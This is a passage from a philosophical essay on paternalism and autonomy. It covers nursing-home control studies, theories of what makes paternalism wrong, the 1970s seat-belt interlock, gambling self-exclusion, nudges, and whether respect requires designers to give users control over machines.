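These figures come from 45 people, about half of those the researchers hoped to study. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, raises the more serious problem that everyone on a floor got the same treatment, which was meant to keep residents from comparing treatments. One floor might have had kinder nurses, more sunshine, or fitter residents who could manage the stairs, and with only two floors, random assignment does very little to even out such differences. The treatment also combined a speech, some choices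 and a plant, so nobody can tell which helped. The second floor also heard a speech, which said the staff would take care of everything. This may have lowered people's spirits, in which case part of the difference between the floors would be due to harm from that speech and not a benefit of having choices.

Rodin and Langer published an eighteen-month follow-up in 1977. Nurses still rated the residents who had received the message about responsibility more favourably, and fewer of those residents had died. The finding about deaths made the study famous, but the journal printed a correction to it the following year. The *z*-score, which measures how large a difference is compared with what chance alone would typically produce, was 1.73, not 3.14. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the one first reported less than twice in a thousand tries, and one as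 large as the corrected figure about eight times in a hundred. Even that calculation assumes that the researchers assigned each resident separately, which they did not.

According to the correction, the mortality findings need "a more cautious interpretation". Hall goes further and says that there was no true effect on mortality, but a result that narrowly misses significance can't show whether there was one.

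Many people who rely on the study have never heard of the correction. According to McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, the psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction. In 2014 Stuart McKelvie, who regularly taught the two papers, reread them and saw no serious errors. He considered it a strength that the people rating residents did not know which group each resident was in. He asked other psychology teachers on a mailing list whether he had missed any serious criticisms, and Tollefsrud (2014) posted a link to the correction in the same thread.

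Richard Schulz did another nursing-home experiment in the 1970s that bears more directly on *losing* control. Students visited the residents. Some residents could decide when the visits happened and how long they lasted, others only knew in advance when to expect them, and others got visits at random. The first two groups did about equally well, and better than the third, so knowing when visits would happen may have helped as much as controlling them. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up after the visits had stopped, the residents who had benefited had declined sharply, while the rest had stayed about the same. This is some evidence that giving people control and then withdrawing it can leave them worse off than never giving it, though these residents had also lost their visitors, which may have contributed to the decline.

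Surveys cover far more people. Many draw on self-determination theory, a psychological theory that counts autonomy among people's basic needs. A 2018 meta-analysis by Gavin Slemp and colleagues combined 72 studies of managers who give employees choices and take their point of view seriously. Employees of such managers tended to report greater well-being and more engagement with their work. Another 2018 meta-analysis, by Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda, found a moderate correlation between autonomy and well-being in both the United States and East Asia, which is evidence against the idea that only Westerners benefit. But these are mostly correlations between people's own reports, and happier employees may describe their managers more generously.

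The surveys also mainly measure whether people *feel* autonomous, and that feeling can be mistaken. In *The Importance of Perceived Control* (1977), an article on experiments with humans and animals, Perlmuter and Monty reported that even an illusion of control significantly improves performance in a variety of situations. If that is right, a car company might make its riders calmer and more alert by installing an ethics menu that isn't connected to anything, giving them much of the psychological benefit of choosing without letting them decide anything.

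I think living for years with almost no say is probably bad for people, and it may make some of them less able to run their lives. The nursing-home studies modestly support this. But they concern a whole way of life, which fits Mackenzie's view that it takes a pattern of treatment to undermine someone's self-governance. They give no reason to think that one blocked choice, or one missing menu, has either effect.

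### Denying a status without damaging it

An eligible voter still has her right to vote after an official turns her away, which is why she can complain. A restriction might likewise treat someone as though she lacked the status of a person, while leaving that status unchanged.

In a hypothetical case, a firm in Oslo writes to Nora to offer her a job. Her brother opens the letter and burns it because he thinks she would be lonely in Norway. Nora is a competent adult, and whether to take the job is clearly her decision. Philosophers who write about paternalism agree that her brother has wronged her, but they disagree about how.

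On Seana Shiffrin's view, the brother wrongs Nora by substituting his judgment for hers, on a matter that is hers to control, because he thinks his is better. Shiffrin would count this as a wrong even if he weren't acting for Nora's good, as long as he took over the matter because he thought he would handle it better than she would.

Because Shiffrin gives so much weight to the reason for an intervention, she can defend some that look paternalistic. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract whose terms are grossly unfair, and critics object that they are protecting adults from their own bargains. Shiffrin answers that a court may refuse because it doesn't want to help one party exploit the other, without thinking that it knows the weaker party's interests better than he does. He escapes the contract under either reason, but he is insulted only if the court refuses because it thinks it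 knows his interests better.

On Jonathan Quong's definition, someone acts paternalistically if he tries to improve another person's life because he doubts her ability to make the right decision herself, even with the relevant information. This includes acts that don't restrict anyone. If I give a friend groceries instead of money because I think he would waste the money, I am being paternalistic on this definition, although he has more options than before. Quong thinks paternalism is usually wrong because it treats adults, who have the moral status of free and equal persons, as if they couldn't plan and pursue a good life.

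One objection to Quong is that the unfavorable judgment behind a restriction may be true. Plenty of people are bad with money, and their friends know it. If merely believing this about someone insulted her, many ordinary beliefs about friends would be insults. Quong can reply that what matters is acting on the belief, but he would then need to explain why acting on a true belief about someone denies her status when holding it does not.

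Conversely, a restriction can mistreat someone without expressing any doubt about her ability to choose. Suppose I hide a mountaineer's boots before a dangerous climb. I may think she has assessed the risk perfectly and is choosing well by her own standards, but care more about her survival than about those standards. I have still treated her at least as badly as someone who hid her boots because he thought she had misread the weather forecast.

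David Birks makes a related criticism of all views that say paternalism is wrong because it demeans or diminishes a person's moral status. He thinks these views are too broad, and argues that they are also too narrow because they can't account for some of the most objectionable interventions, those that override people's ends and not merely their choice of means. If he is right, the denial of someone's status as a person doesn't fully explain what is wrong with paternalism, even in cases where paternalism does deny it.

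Daniel Groll's explanation depends less on what the brother thinks of Nora. Groll says that a person's will can count in two ways. It can be one consideration among others, because frustrating people makes them unhappy and because they often know what suits them. Or it can *settle* the matter, so that the other considerations no longer decide what to do. Nora's brother may have thought hard about how much she wanted to live abroad and given her wishes plenty of weight, but concluded that loneliness outweighed them. On Groll's account, he was wrong to weigh her wishes against other considerations because the decision was hers to make.

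Stephen Darwall also regards paternalism as mainly a failure of respect. On his view, someone who cares about Nora attends to what would be good for her, while someone who respects her recognises that she may demand, within limits, to make her own choices. The brother could care about her a great deal and still fail to respect her.

Groll and Darwall can easily explain the mountaineer case, since hiding her boots ignores her authority whatever I think of her abilities. Their accounts also fit Mackenzie's idea of normative authority. But Groll and Darwall take this authority for granted. They can explain what the brother did wrong only if the decision was Nora's, and they don't tell us which decisions are hers or why. Neither gives a sceptic a reason to believe that people have a right to decide about their careers.

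Laitinen and Sahlgren connect this kind of wrong with the gradual damage discussed earlier. They hold that it is wrong to treat someone who can govern herself as if she can't, and they note that she may come to believe it. She can lose confidence in her status even if nobody can take it away.

### Three versions of the burnt letter

Suppose first that Nora never learns about the letter. She doesn't feel that she has lost control, so none of the psychological evidence applies to her. If she would have accepted the job, her life has taken a course she would not have chosen, and on the interest view, that can count as a serious loss. If she would have turned it down, her life goes almost as it would have gone anyway, and it still fits her values, so there is no alienation. But she did not have the final say, and the brother ignored her authority just as completely as if she had wanted the job.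 He has therefore wronged her as much, or nearly as much, even though he has hardly harmed her.

A person may have an interest in having the final say over her own decisions, in which case losing it would harm her. But if she is worse off only because someone wronged her, calling this a harm adds nothing to the complaint that she was wronged.

Suppose the brother was right. The Oslo firm goes bankrupt within six months, and Nora would have been stranded there without a salary. Years later he tells her, and she says, "I'm glad I didn't go, and you had no right to do that." Her two statements are consistent. Burning the letter spared her a miserable year, so she was probably not harmed overall, though a defender of the interest view may say that she still lost something. On Shiffrin's account, and on Groll's and Darwall's, it makes no difference that he was right, since he still substituted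 his judgment for hers. Nora may forgive him, but her forgiveness would presuppose that he wronged her.

Her gladness might even count as hypothetical consent, if she would have asked him to burn any offer from a firm about to fail. That would show that he had kept her life in line with her values, but not that he had left the decision to her.

In the third version, there is no brother. The offer arrives by email, and Nora's mail program hides it because, according to other users' records, people who answer messages like this one often regret it. Nobody at the company that makes the program has heard of Nora, and the program has no opinion of her or anyone else.

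Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that such a system can't literally respect or disrespect anybody, because it isn't a moral agent and has no duties. They say it falls under "ought-to-be norms", which concern how things should be rather than what someone should do. For example, a smoke alarm ought to go off when there is a fire. The alarm has no duty to do so, but the manufacturer and the landlord have duties to make sure that it does. Likewise, if mail programs ought not to hide job offers from competent adults, the people who design and use them have a duty to make sure that they don't.

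So if someone's judgment has replaced Nora's, it must be a human being's. Perhaps the engineers built the feature because they believed that users make foolish decisions about jobs. That would be the negative judgment Quong describes, applied to users in general. It is less personal than the brother's, so some people will find it less insulting, though others will mind being treated as an average. Laitinen and Sahlgren ask whether a system that works from past data about groups can be sensitive to an individual's capacity to author her own life.

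But perhaps the engineers had no such belief. They may have just told the program to reduce later complaints, and hiding job offers turned out to do that. The program learned from the regrets of earlier users, who were judging their own lives, not Nora's. In that case nobody judged Nora's ability or claimed to know her interests better than she did, so the accounts based on judgment can't easily explain how she was insulted. Groll's and Darwall's accounts handle the case better because, whatever the engineers thought, they released a program that gave Nora's will no role in a decision that was hers. They can be at fault for that even if they had no view about her.

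In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a court case that shows how hard it can be to say whose judgment a machine's output expresses. In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five crimes after a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges. The judge ordered a pre-sentence report that used COMPAS, a commercial program that turns facts such as earlier arrests, employment and stability of residence into bar charts of risk. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, including violent reoffending.

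Imprisonment raises the same question, although it isn't paternalism. The company that made COMPAS chose which facts the program would count, and warned that its purpose was to identify offenders who could benefit from intervention. The program produced a bar chart, and the judge had to decide what it meant for one man's sentence. Rubel and colleagues use the term *agency laundering* for letting a technology obscure one's own responsibility, which makes it harder for others to demand an explanation. A judge who said that the chart had settled the matter would be doing this, because he chose to treat it as decisive.

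Waymo's software wasn't designed to judge Fulop either. The company may bar riders from taking the wheel because it has a low opinion of frightened passengers, or only because it can't check who in the car is sober and able to drive. On Quong's account, the reason would matter a great deal. On Groll's and Darwall's accounts, the main issue is whether the decision to move the car away was Fulop's to make, which depends partly on what Waymo owed the man standing beside the car.

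## When restricting a choice is compatible with respect

Even when a decision belongs to someone, others can sometimes stop her from carrying it out and still respect her. Suppose the Oslo firm that offered Nora a job was a front for people traffickers, and her brother found out while she was boarding the plane. Hardly anyone would blame him for asking the airline to stop her. She doesn't know what she is choosing and would be horrified if she did. Most other reasons for restricting choices are harder to defend.

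### Mistakes about the facts

In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. On Mill's view this does not restrict the man's liberty, since being free means doing what one wants, and he doesn't want to fall into the water. If there is time, a warning should be enough, and a man who knows the danger may normally decide for himself whether to risk it.

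Stopping the man is soft paternalism because he isn't voluntarily choosing to fall. Some writers call paternalism "soft" when its methods are mild, but that is a different distinction. Seizing someone on a bridge is not mild, and even a gentle intervention can interfere with a fully voluntary choice.

Anyone who restricts a choice on this ground has to identify a particular mistake and show that the person would choose differently without it. The restriction should also end once she has the facts.

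Feinberg applied the idea to motorcyclists. He thought that making them wear helmets would be hard paternalism, and wrong, but that the state could make them take a safety course and then let them decide about helmets for themselves. Cohen, reviewing the philosopher Jason Hanna's 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*, reports Hanna's objection that this position is unstable. If the state may make unwilling riders take the course for their own good, hard paternalism is sometimes acceptable. If it may not, requiring the course is as wrong as requiring helmets, because it restricts a competent adult's freedom to decide how much to learn before choosing.

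Feinberg could reply that the course ensures the choice is voluntary. This is a fair defence of requiring it for novices, but not for a retired racing mechanic who used to teach it. Letting riders skip the course if they pass a short test would fit Feinberg's reasons better.

People misuse this justification by counting too much as a mistake. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, observes that many riders know that going without a helmet is dangerous but don't vividly imagine the injury. She thinks we spend most of our lives only "sort of" knowing the relevant facts, and concludes that there is no clear line between informed and uninformed choices. But if an informed choice required vividly imagining every consequence, hardly anyone's decision to marry would have been informed. An official who can't name anything the rider has got wrong probably just disagrees with his choice.

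### Competence for the decision at hand

Giving people information doesn't help if they can't use it. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a *functional* test, based on how someone makes a particular decision at a particular time, not on her diagnosis or what she decides. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Because the test applies to one decision at a time, a man with dementia may be unable to handle the sale of his house but able to decide who visits him.

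Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults are presumed to have capacity, and anyone who wants to decide for them must show otherwise. Others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating her as unable to do so. An unwise decision does not prove incapacity. If someone lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work.

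The requirement to "use or weigh" information is the easiest to abuse. Suppose an 85-year-old widow has fallen four times and insists on going home from hospital. She can explain the risks accurately, and she says she would rather die in her own kitchen than live in a nursing home. A doctor who can't imagine accepting that risk may decide that she hasn't really weighed it, in which case the test measures only whether she agrees with him. If nobody questioned her capacity while she was accepting treatment, that is a warning sign.

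Declaring whole groups incompetent is a much worse abuse. Mill limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excluded children. But he also excluded what he called backward societies, and thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern them if it aimed at their improvement. A functional test would have ruled this out because it requires evidence about each person.

Children are the one group whose choices almost every society still restricts regardless of individual ability. Small children are not capable of making most important decisions, but a bright fourteen-year-old is capable of making many, and her parents may still make her go to school. Feinberg argued that a child has a right to an open future, so adults may restrict her now to protect choices she will have later. This is a much stronger reason to make her learn mathematics than to train her only for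 the family business. Since the *Gillick* case of 1985, English law has allowed a child under sixteen to consent to medical treatment if she understands well enough what it involves.

### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements called *Ulysses agreements*. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder might write that if she becomes manic, her doctors should treat her in hospital even if she objects. Doctors who do this override her objections at the time, but they are following her own earlier instructions.

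Before doctors use a patient's self-binding agreement to override her later objection to treatment, they need to know that she made it freely, that she understood it, and that it covers her current situation. They also need to know that her objection comes from the illness she was guarding against, which may be hard to establish. If she has since read about a drug's side effects and calmly says she would rather not take it, she has changed her mind, as anyone may. If a hospital made her sign the agreement before it would discharge her, the agreement isn't really self-binding.

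Gamblers in Great Britain can also bind themselves, using a scheme called GAMSTOP to bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They can't cancel early. Holding them to this is harder to justify than in the psychiatric case, because a man who tries to bet four months later may be sober and fully competent, so we need a reason why his earlier decision should prevail.

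The restriction is compatible with respect partly because the websites only decline to take his bet, and nobody owes him a bet. He also gave them permission to refuse him on exactly the occasions when he would ask them not to. He could not give such permission if he were able to withdraw it at any moment. The fixed term matters because it keeps a decision made on one bad night from binding him for life.

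### Risks to other people

Few people deny that society may stop someone from wrongfully harming others. To justify a restriction on these grounds, officials have to show that a choice threatens something to which other people have a claim, that the threat is serious enough, and that the restriction would reduce it. People disagree mainly about what others have a claim to. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* counts failing in a positive duty to help someone as wrongfully harming them, and says these duties may include duties of social justice. On this definition, a father who drinks away his child support wrongfully harms his children, which seems right. But a surgeon who retires at fifty to go sailing might also be wrongfully harming the patients she would have treated, if she has a duty to help them.

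Officials can also use public costs as cover for paternalism. Someone who thinks people should drink less for their own sake may find it easier to talk about the cost to hospitals. In *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism*, Wilkinson (2025) accepts that some public health policies might save treatment costs, reduce inequities or correct market failures. But he argues that many would not, and that the best case for many public health policies is paternalistic. One test is to ask an official whether she would keep the policy if it saved the public no money. If she would, she should defend it as paternalism.

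### Conly and Hanna's case for hard paternalism

Conly does defend paternalism openly. In her opening example, a man is about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would tell him, and if he didn't believe her, she would grab his arm. She thinks many everyday situations are essentially the same. Her argument has four main premises:

- We value people's liberty because we think they are rational agents, well suited to running their own lives.
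- Psychologists and behavioural economists have shown that people reason badly in predictable ways. A review from the libertarian Future of Freedom Foundation, summarising her evidence, mentions confirmation bias, unreasonable discounting of future consequences, and undue optimism about risks.
- Information and incentives don't correct these errors well enough. When Conly wrote, about 20 percent of American adults smoked, although smokers typically wished they had never started.
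- When such errors keep people from reaching their own goals, a law that removes the bad option can give them more than it takes away.

Conly concludes that governments should ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, limit personal debt and require people to save more. She intends these laws to help people get what they themselves ultimately want. She judges whether such a law is acceptable only by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the resentment it causes.

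She denies that this is disrespectful, since judging someone's abilities accurately and responding appropriately does not show disrespect. She also doesn't think it gives an elite the right to rule, because everyone makes these errors. Elected officials can help because they are not facing the temptation when they make the law.

Hanna relies less on psychology. As Cohen describes his view, the fact that an intervention would advance someone's interests always counts in its favour. On this view, the intervention is permissible if, all things considered, it serves that person's best interest and doesn't wrong anyone else.

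Hanna argues that the usual objections to paternalism either apply only to bad paternalism or would also condemn things we accept. If American drug laws systematically disadvantage people of colour, that is an objection to discriminatory laws, not to paternalism. If doubting an adult's prudence is an insult, then it is also insulting to require students to submit advance drafts of papers, or to require everyone to get a prescription for certain drugs.

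### The freedom to fail

Cohen replies with William Glod's example of a woman who wants to make her own decisions and live with the results, even bad ones. She would rather be free to smoke, and perhaps die of it, than have others prevent her. Conly's evidence about bias doesn't undermine her position, because she never claimed to choose well. Hanna thinks nobody can wrong her by intervening in her best interest, but Cohen finds the woman's position reasonable and thinks it gives her an objection specifically to paternalism.

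Ms B's case supports Cohen. Hanna, like an interest theorist, can defend Ms B's refusal only if it served her best interest overall. But most people who side with Ms B don't think they need to settle whether it did first.

However, many people don't want the freedom to fail, at least not in every part of their lives. A smoker who wishes that shops would stop selling cigarettes could complain that he is suffering for someone else's principles. Cohen accepts that his view might leave compulsory pensions and prescription laws without a paternalistic justification, which some readers will see as an objection to it.

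Wilkinson objects instead that many unhealthy choices may not be errors. In *Do public health measures really make us happier?* (University of Auckland, 2025), he says that public health advocates generally assume that healthier people are better off, although health is neither the only value nor the most important one. A seventy-year-old might have cheese and wine every evening, knowing that this may shorten his life by two years. To show that he is mistaken by his own standards, Conly would have to show that he wants the two years more than the cheese and wine.

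Wilkinson makes an exception for smoking, because he thinks the evidence supports discouraging it. Smoking is also Conly's best example, but they disagree about how much the state may do, since she would ban cigarettes. Smoking in the United States has fallen considerably since she wrote, without a ban. Her trust in legislators is also open to question, because votes and donations may well influence them even if cigarettes don't tempt them.

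For other unhealthy choices, Wilkinson thinks the evidence is too weak to justify most interventions. He concludes "only that they have not been justified", not that they are unjustifiable, which puts the burden of proof on the state. An essay collection from the Faculty of Public Health reports an opposing argument, that public health is a right of citizens and a state that fails to protect it could be negligent. This is convincing for providing clean water, which takes no decision away from anyone, but much less so for banning somebody's favourite biscuits, which would override a decision that seems to be theirs.

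In *Government Paternalism*, Le Grand and New find evidence of significant reasoning failure in people's decisions about smoking and pensions. They think this justifies some form of intervention, as long as its effect on autonomy is minimal.

### Nudges

A *nudge* can limit the effect on autonomy by changing how people encounter their options without removing any of them. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, or a cafeteria might put the fruit where customers see it first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this approach *libertarian paternalism*.

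Conly thinks nudging is "the worst of both worlds" because it manipulates people, which fails to respect their capacity for rational choice, and still leaves them free to make the same bad decisions. Hanna thinks nudges need not be manipulative, because they can help people act on the best reasons they have.

Which of them is right depends on the nudge. The pension scheme needs a default, because new employees must be either in or out until they choose. If the employer picks the option most of them would want, explains it and lets them leave easily, the decision is still theirs. The decision isn't theirs if the default works only as long as they don't notice it, or if opting out takes six forms and a phone call. A travel company that ticks the insurance box for its customers relies on the same inertia as the pension scheme, so the technique doesn't guarantee good intentions. A designer could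 ask herself whether she would be willing to tell users exactly how a nudge works.

### The car that would not start

From August 1973, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required almost all new cars to have an *ignition interlock*, a much stronger measure than a nudge. It was meant to keep the engine from starting until the driver and any front passenger had fastened their seat belts.

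NHTSA did little testing before the rule. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) identifies only one relevant study that the agency had funded by then, a comparison of rental cars. Drivers used belts on 56 percent of trips in cars with the interlock, about 50 percent in cars with only a light and buzzer, and 23 percent in cars with neither. The difference between the interlock and the buzzer was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

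Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, used roadside observers in 19 cities to measure belt use. In February 1974, 64 percent of drivers and front passengers in 1974 cars were wearing both lap and shoulder belts. By November this had fallen to 41 percent, and Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in a follow-up, *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, found 35 percent in June 1975. In 1973 cars, which had a light and buzzer, use of both belts stayed between about 3 and 6 percent.

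This comparison overstates the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a new combined lap and shoulder belt, while many people in older cars wore only the lap belt. The difference is still large if we count everyone who wore at least a lap belt in late 1974: 51 percent in the 1974 cars and 28 percent in the 1973 cars.

Interviewers for Westefeld and Phillips telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars and found that 59 percent had an unfavourable impression of the seat-belt interlock. A third said someone had disabled theirs, usually by unplugging the sensor in the seat. Another 13 percent got round it in other ways, such as buckling the belt behind their backs. Almost a fifth reported malfunctions, most often that the car would not start even with the belt fastened.

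Even among drivers who said they usually wore both belts, 41 percent had an unfavourable impression of the interlock. It rarely stopped them from doing what they wanted. They may have resented losing the final say, or they may just have been tired of cars that wouldn't start.

Automotive Fleet reported that Roy Haeusler, Chrysler's chief safety engineer, considered the seat-belt interlock a reminder and not a "compeller", because people could still sit on the buckled belt. Many drivers disagreed. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly complained that she couldn't even move her car in or out of the garage without buckling up. The law prevented her dealer from disabling the system, but she writes in *auto seat belts* that her teenage sons managed to do it after two weeks.

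Drivers also wrote to Congress. According to Time's *SAFETY*, the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement, and few members seemed to realise that their amendment also threatened plans for compulsory air bags. In October 1974, about a year after the rule took effect, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* still bars any safety standard that requires an interlock, although a 2012 amendment removed the limit on buzzers.

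The short reminder that replaced the interlock had almost no effect. In a study of rental cars, 13.1 percent of drivers with the reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8 percent without it. State laws worked much better. According to the Transportation Research Board, belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to about 75 percent in the early 2000s, largely because of laws requiring belts and well-publicised enforcement.

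Conly could cite these laws as evidence that coercion can work and that people get used to it. She could also accept that the interlock failed, since her test counts anger and breakdowns against a measure. Hanna would say the drivers' safety always counted in favour of the interlock, but he would not have to defend a device that stranded people who had already buckled up. Glod's chooser would object even to an interlock that never broke down. She would also object to the belt laws, though a fine, unlike an interlock, would still let her drive off unbelted in an emergency.

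Feinberg's kind of soft paternalist would want to treat drivers differently depending on why they don't wear seat belts. The Transportation Research Board describes about a fifth of drivers as part-time users, many of whom want to be wearing a belt in a crash but forget or don't bother on short trips. For those who forget, an interlock only does what they already want. About 4 percent of drivers rarely or never wear belts, mostly because they dislike them. A driver who has disconnected his interlock has given fairly good evidence that his choice is voluntary. A persistent reminder that drivers can switch off would help part-time users without forcing belts on people who don't want them.

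If we ask, as Wilkinson does, whether the choice is a mistake, seat-belt rules have more support than most rules about food. Putting on a belt takes a few seconds and wearing it may be uncomfortable, but it reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45 percent. Few people have a reason for going without a belt that matters to their lives as the seventy-year-old's dinners matter to his.

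The interlock might work better today. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes an experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety on 32 Maryland drivers recently cited for not wearing belts. The researchers found that an interlock that kept the car from going into gear was considerably more effective than a reminder. That would matter a great deal to Conly, but it doesn't answer Glod's chooser, who never claimed that interlocks don't work.

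### Whether to stop one more bet

Suppose Owen has lost £900 on a betting website since 10 p.m., and at 2 a.m. he tries to deposit another £500. A designer at the company, or an official who regulates it, could decide what the website should do by asking these questions in order.

1. Does Owen know what he is doing? The website can show him how much he has lost. If he is playing roulette and thinks a win is due, it can tell him that earlier spins don't affect the next one.
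2. Is he able to make this decision now? The website can't examine him, so it should presume that he is. But if he has never bet more than £20 before, it could make him wait until morning. This would cost a competent man very little, and might save a drunk or manic one his savings.
3. Has he already decided this? If he set himself a limit of £1,000 a month, the website should refuse the deposit. He can raise the limit, but the change should take effect only after a delay.
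4. Does anyone else have a claim? If the money belongs to his employer, the website must not accept it. If it is his own but his family needs it for the rent, they may have a claim on him, though the website will seldom know.
5. Should it stop him purely for his own good? That would require evidence that he is mistaken by his own standards, that a ban would help him and not just send him to another website, and that nothing milder would do.

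Suppose Owen has set no limit, reads the figures, waits until morning and still wants to bet his own money. The designer probably can't show what the last question requires, so the website should accept the deposit and tell him how he can exclude himself. But the company makes money when Owen loses, so it has a strong incentive to judge him competent and well informed as quickly as possible. The official should therefore decide how long he has to wait.

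## Whether respect requires giving people control over machines

Suppose Owen's betting website had never let customers set a monthly limit. He could still have bet or stopped whenever he liked. He might wish the company had offered limits, and it would probably have been a better company if it had. But it is harder to say that it failed to respect his authority, because it would not have overridden any of his decisions.

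The 2020 argument for ethics settings does not address this difficulty. Its premise is that others ought to respect people's autonomy, and its conclusion is that manufacturers should build settings users can adjust. But a duty not to take a decision away from someone does not by itself require building her a control. For example, a company that sells a kettle without a temperature dial has not overruled anyone's decision about how to make tea.

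David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992, distinguishes two ways of valuing autonomy. We can respect people's capacity to govern themselves, or we can treat their options as goods and try to give them more. For Velleman, following Kant, respecting that capacity means acting only for reasons we could rationally share with them. We can do this without giving anyone anything to decide. For example, if a kettle company can truthfully say that adding a dial would double the price, most of its customers would probably accept that as a reason for leaving it out.

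### When a machine takes over a decision

Some machines take decisions away from people. Imagine an office where Priya opens the window when she is hot. The owner then seals the windows and installs a system that keeps the air at 21 degrees. Priya can no longer decide when to cool the room, so the duty not to take decisions away may seem enough to require the owner to give her a temperature dial.

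But what people used to decide is an unreliable guide to what they are owed. If Priya has a complaint, a colleague who joined after the building work seems to have the same one, even though he never had a window to open. Automatic gearboxes took over a decision that drivers had made dozens of times on every trip, but hardly anyone thinks the inventors wronged those drivers. Drivers who wanted to change gear themselves could buy a manual car. Raz's requirement that people have an adequate range of options doesn't help Priya much either, because it concerns the options in her life as a whole, and no single product has to provide that range.

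A better question is whether the machine acts on something the user already has authority over, and whether she can refuse it. The air in the office belongs to everyone who breathes it, so Priya can claim at most a share in decisions about it. But if the owner wanted to keep her cool with an implant, he would need her consent, because it is her body, and she could withdraw that consent later. If she could not then have the implant switched off, it would act on her body against her will. The case for giving her a control rests on her authority to refuse, and doesn't require a duty to give people more options.

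Most machines don't act on the user's body. For those, we need some other reason to think that designers owe people a control.

### Scanlon's three reasons to want a choice

In lectures published in 1988, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked why people want outcomes to depend on their own choices. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* gives three reasons:

- **Choosing may get a better result.** A diner usually gets a meal she likes if she orders it herself. Scanlon calls this *predictive* or *instrumental* value. It depends on her condition and on the alternatives, so if she is drunk or doesn't know the cuisine, a friend might order better for her.
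- **The choice may express the chooser.** Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to get something she liked if she chose it. The present means more if it reflects his feelings about her. He calls this *demonstrative* value.
- **Being denied a choice may mark someone as inferior.** If people normally order for themselves, a diner who lets his friends do it may seem to be admitting that he can't. Scanlon calls this *symbolic* value.

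The instrumental reason for giving people control over a machine gets weaker as the machine gets better at guessing what they want. If a sensor on Priya's wrist could detect that she was too warm before she noticed, setting the temperature with a dial might only make her less comfortable. Demonstrative value doesn't disappear in this way. A father making an album of his daughter's first year may not want software to pick the photographs, even if it would pick better ones, because he wants the album to show what he noticed.

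The symbolic value of having control depends on who else has it. If no patient can adjust a certain insulin pump, the pump may be badly designed, but it doesn't mark any patient as less competent than the others. If a clinic locks the controls only for patients over seventy, an alert woman of seventy-five has good reason to feel insulted.

In *Value of choice*, Walker (2020) applies this third reason to medicine. He argues that the opportunity to choose is what matters symbolically, and that a patient who would rather leave the decision to his doctor or daughter loses nothing by doing so. A machine with sensible defaults could therefore respect people who never open its settings menu. Walker also thinks it can be demeaning to make someone prove that she understands the options before she may choose, especially if others don't have to.

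But Walker's account entitles people to much less than they might ask for. A doctor can refuse to give a treatment that would not work without implying that the patient is incompetent. The unwise choices Walker thinks doctors must respect are refusals of treatment, and doctors can usually respect those just by not treating the patient. For machines, this is a stronger argument for letting people switch a function off than for giving them a right to have new functions added.

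Scanlon needs a further step to show that the value of a choice gives people a claim on others. He holds that an institution is legitimate only if we can justify it to each person on grounds that she could not reasonably reject. People can reasonably demand to shape their lives through choices made under fairly good conditions, so they can probably reject an arrangement that denies them such a choice when others could easily provide it.

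This argument does show that respect can require building a control, as well as not taking a decision away, but only when the choice matters enough and the control is cheap enough to build. Designers can't know how much a choice matters to each user. Scanlon says that moral arguments normally rely instead on rough, shared estimates, such as that it is very important to choose what one wears and whom one lives with. People disagree about many other choices. Scanlon thinks it is trivial to lose an uncoerced choice about wearing a seat belt, while others resent even a brief seat belt buzzer.

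### What another option can cost

Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) argues that adding even an inexpensive control can hurt people who are free to ignore it. Choosing takes time and information. It can also make people responsible for things that used to be a matter of luck, and expose them to pressure. In one of Dworkin's examples, discussed by a class at Pomona College, prenatal testing and legal abortion have given parents more choice about whether to have a child with Down's syndrome, so neighbours who would once have helped them may now ask why they went ahead.

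Velleman takes another example from Dworkin. A night cashier in a shop doesn't want to be able to open the safe, because robbers will threaten him only if they think he can. Once they are pointing a gun at him, opening the safe is the best thing he can do, but he would have been better off without the option.

Options can also burden people whom nobody threatens. Once you invite a colleague to dinner, he can come or decline, but he can no longer be absent by default. Velleman thinks that something similar would happen to seriously ill patients if they had a right to euthanasia. Others may see them as choosing to live, rather than as simply being alive, and expect them to justify a choice that leaves their families with less money and sleep. A patient who was glad to be alive might then reasonably decide to die rather than lose the respect of the people she loves.

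Velleman thinks that offering patients the option harms them. The harm doesn't depend on their choosing badly, since he assumes for the sake of argument that they never make mistakes about what is best for them. Asking patients whether they would like to have the option doesn't avoid the problem, because it sends much the same message.

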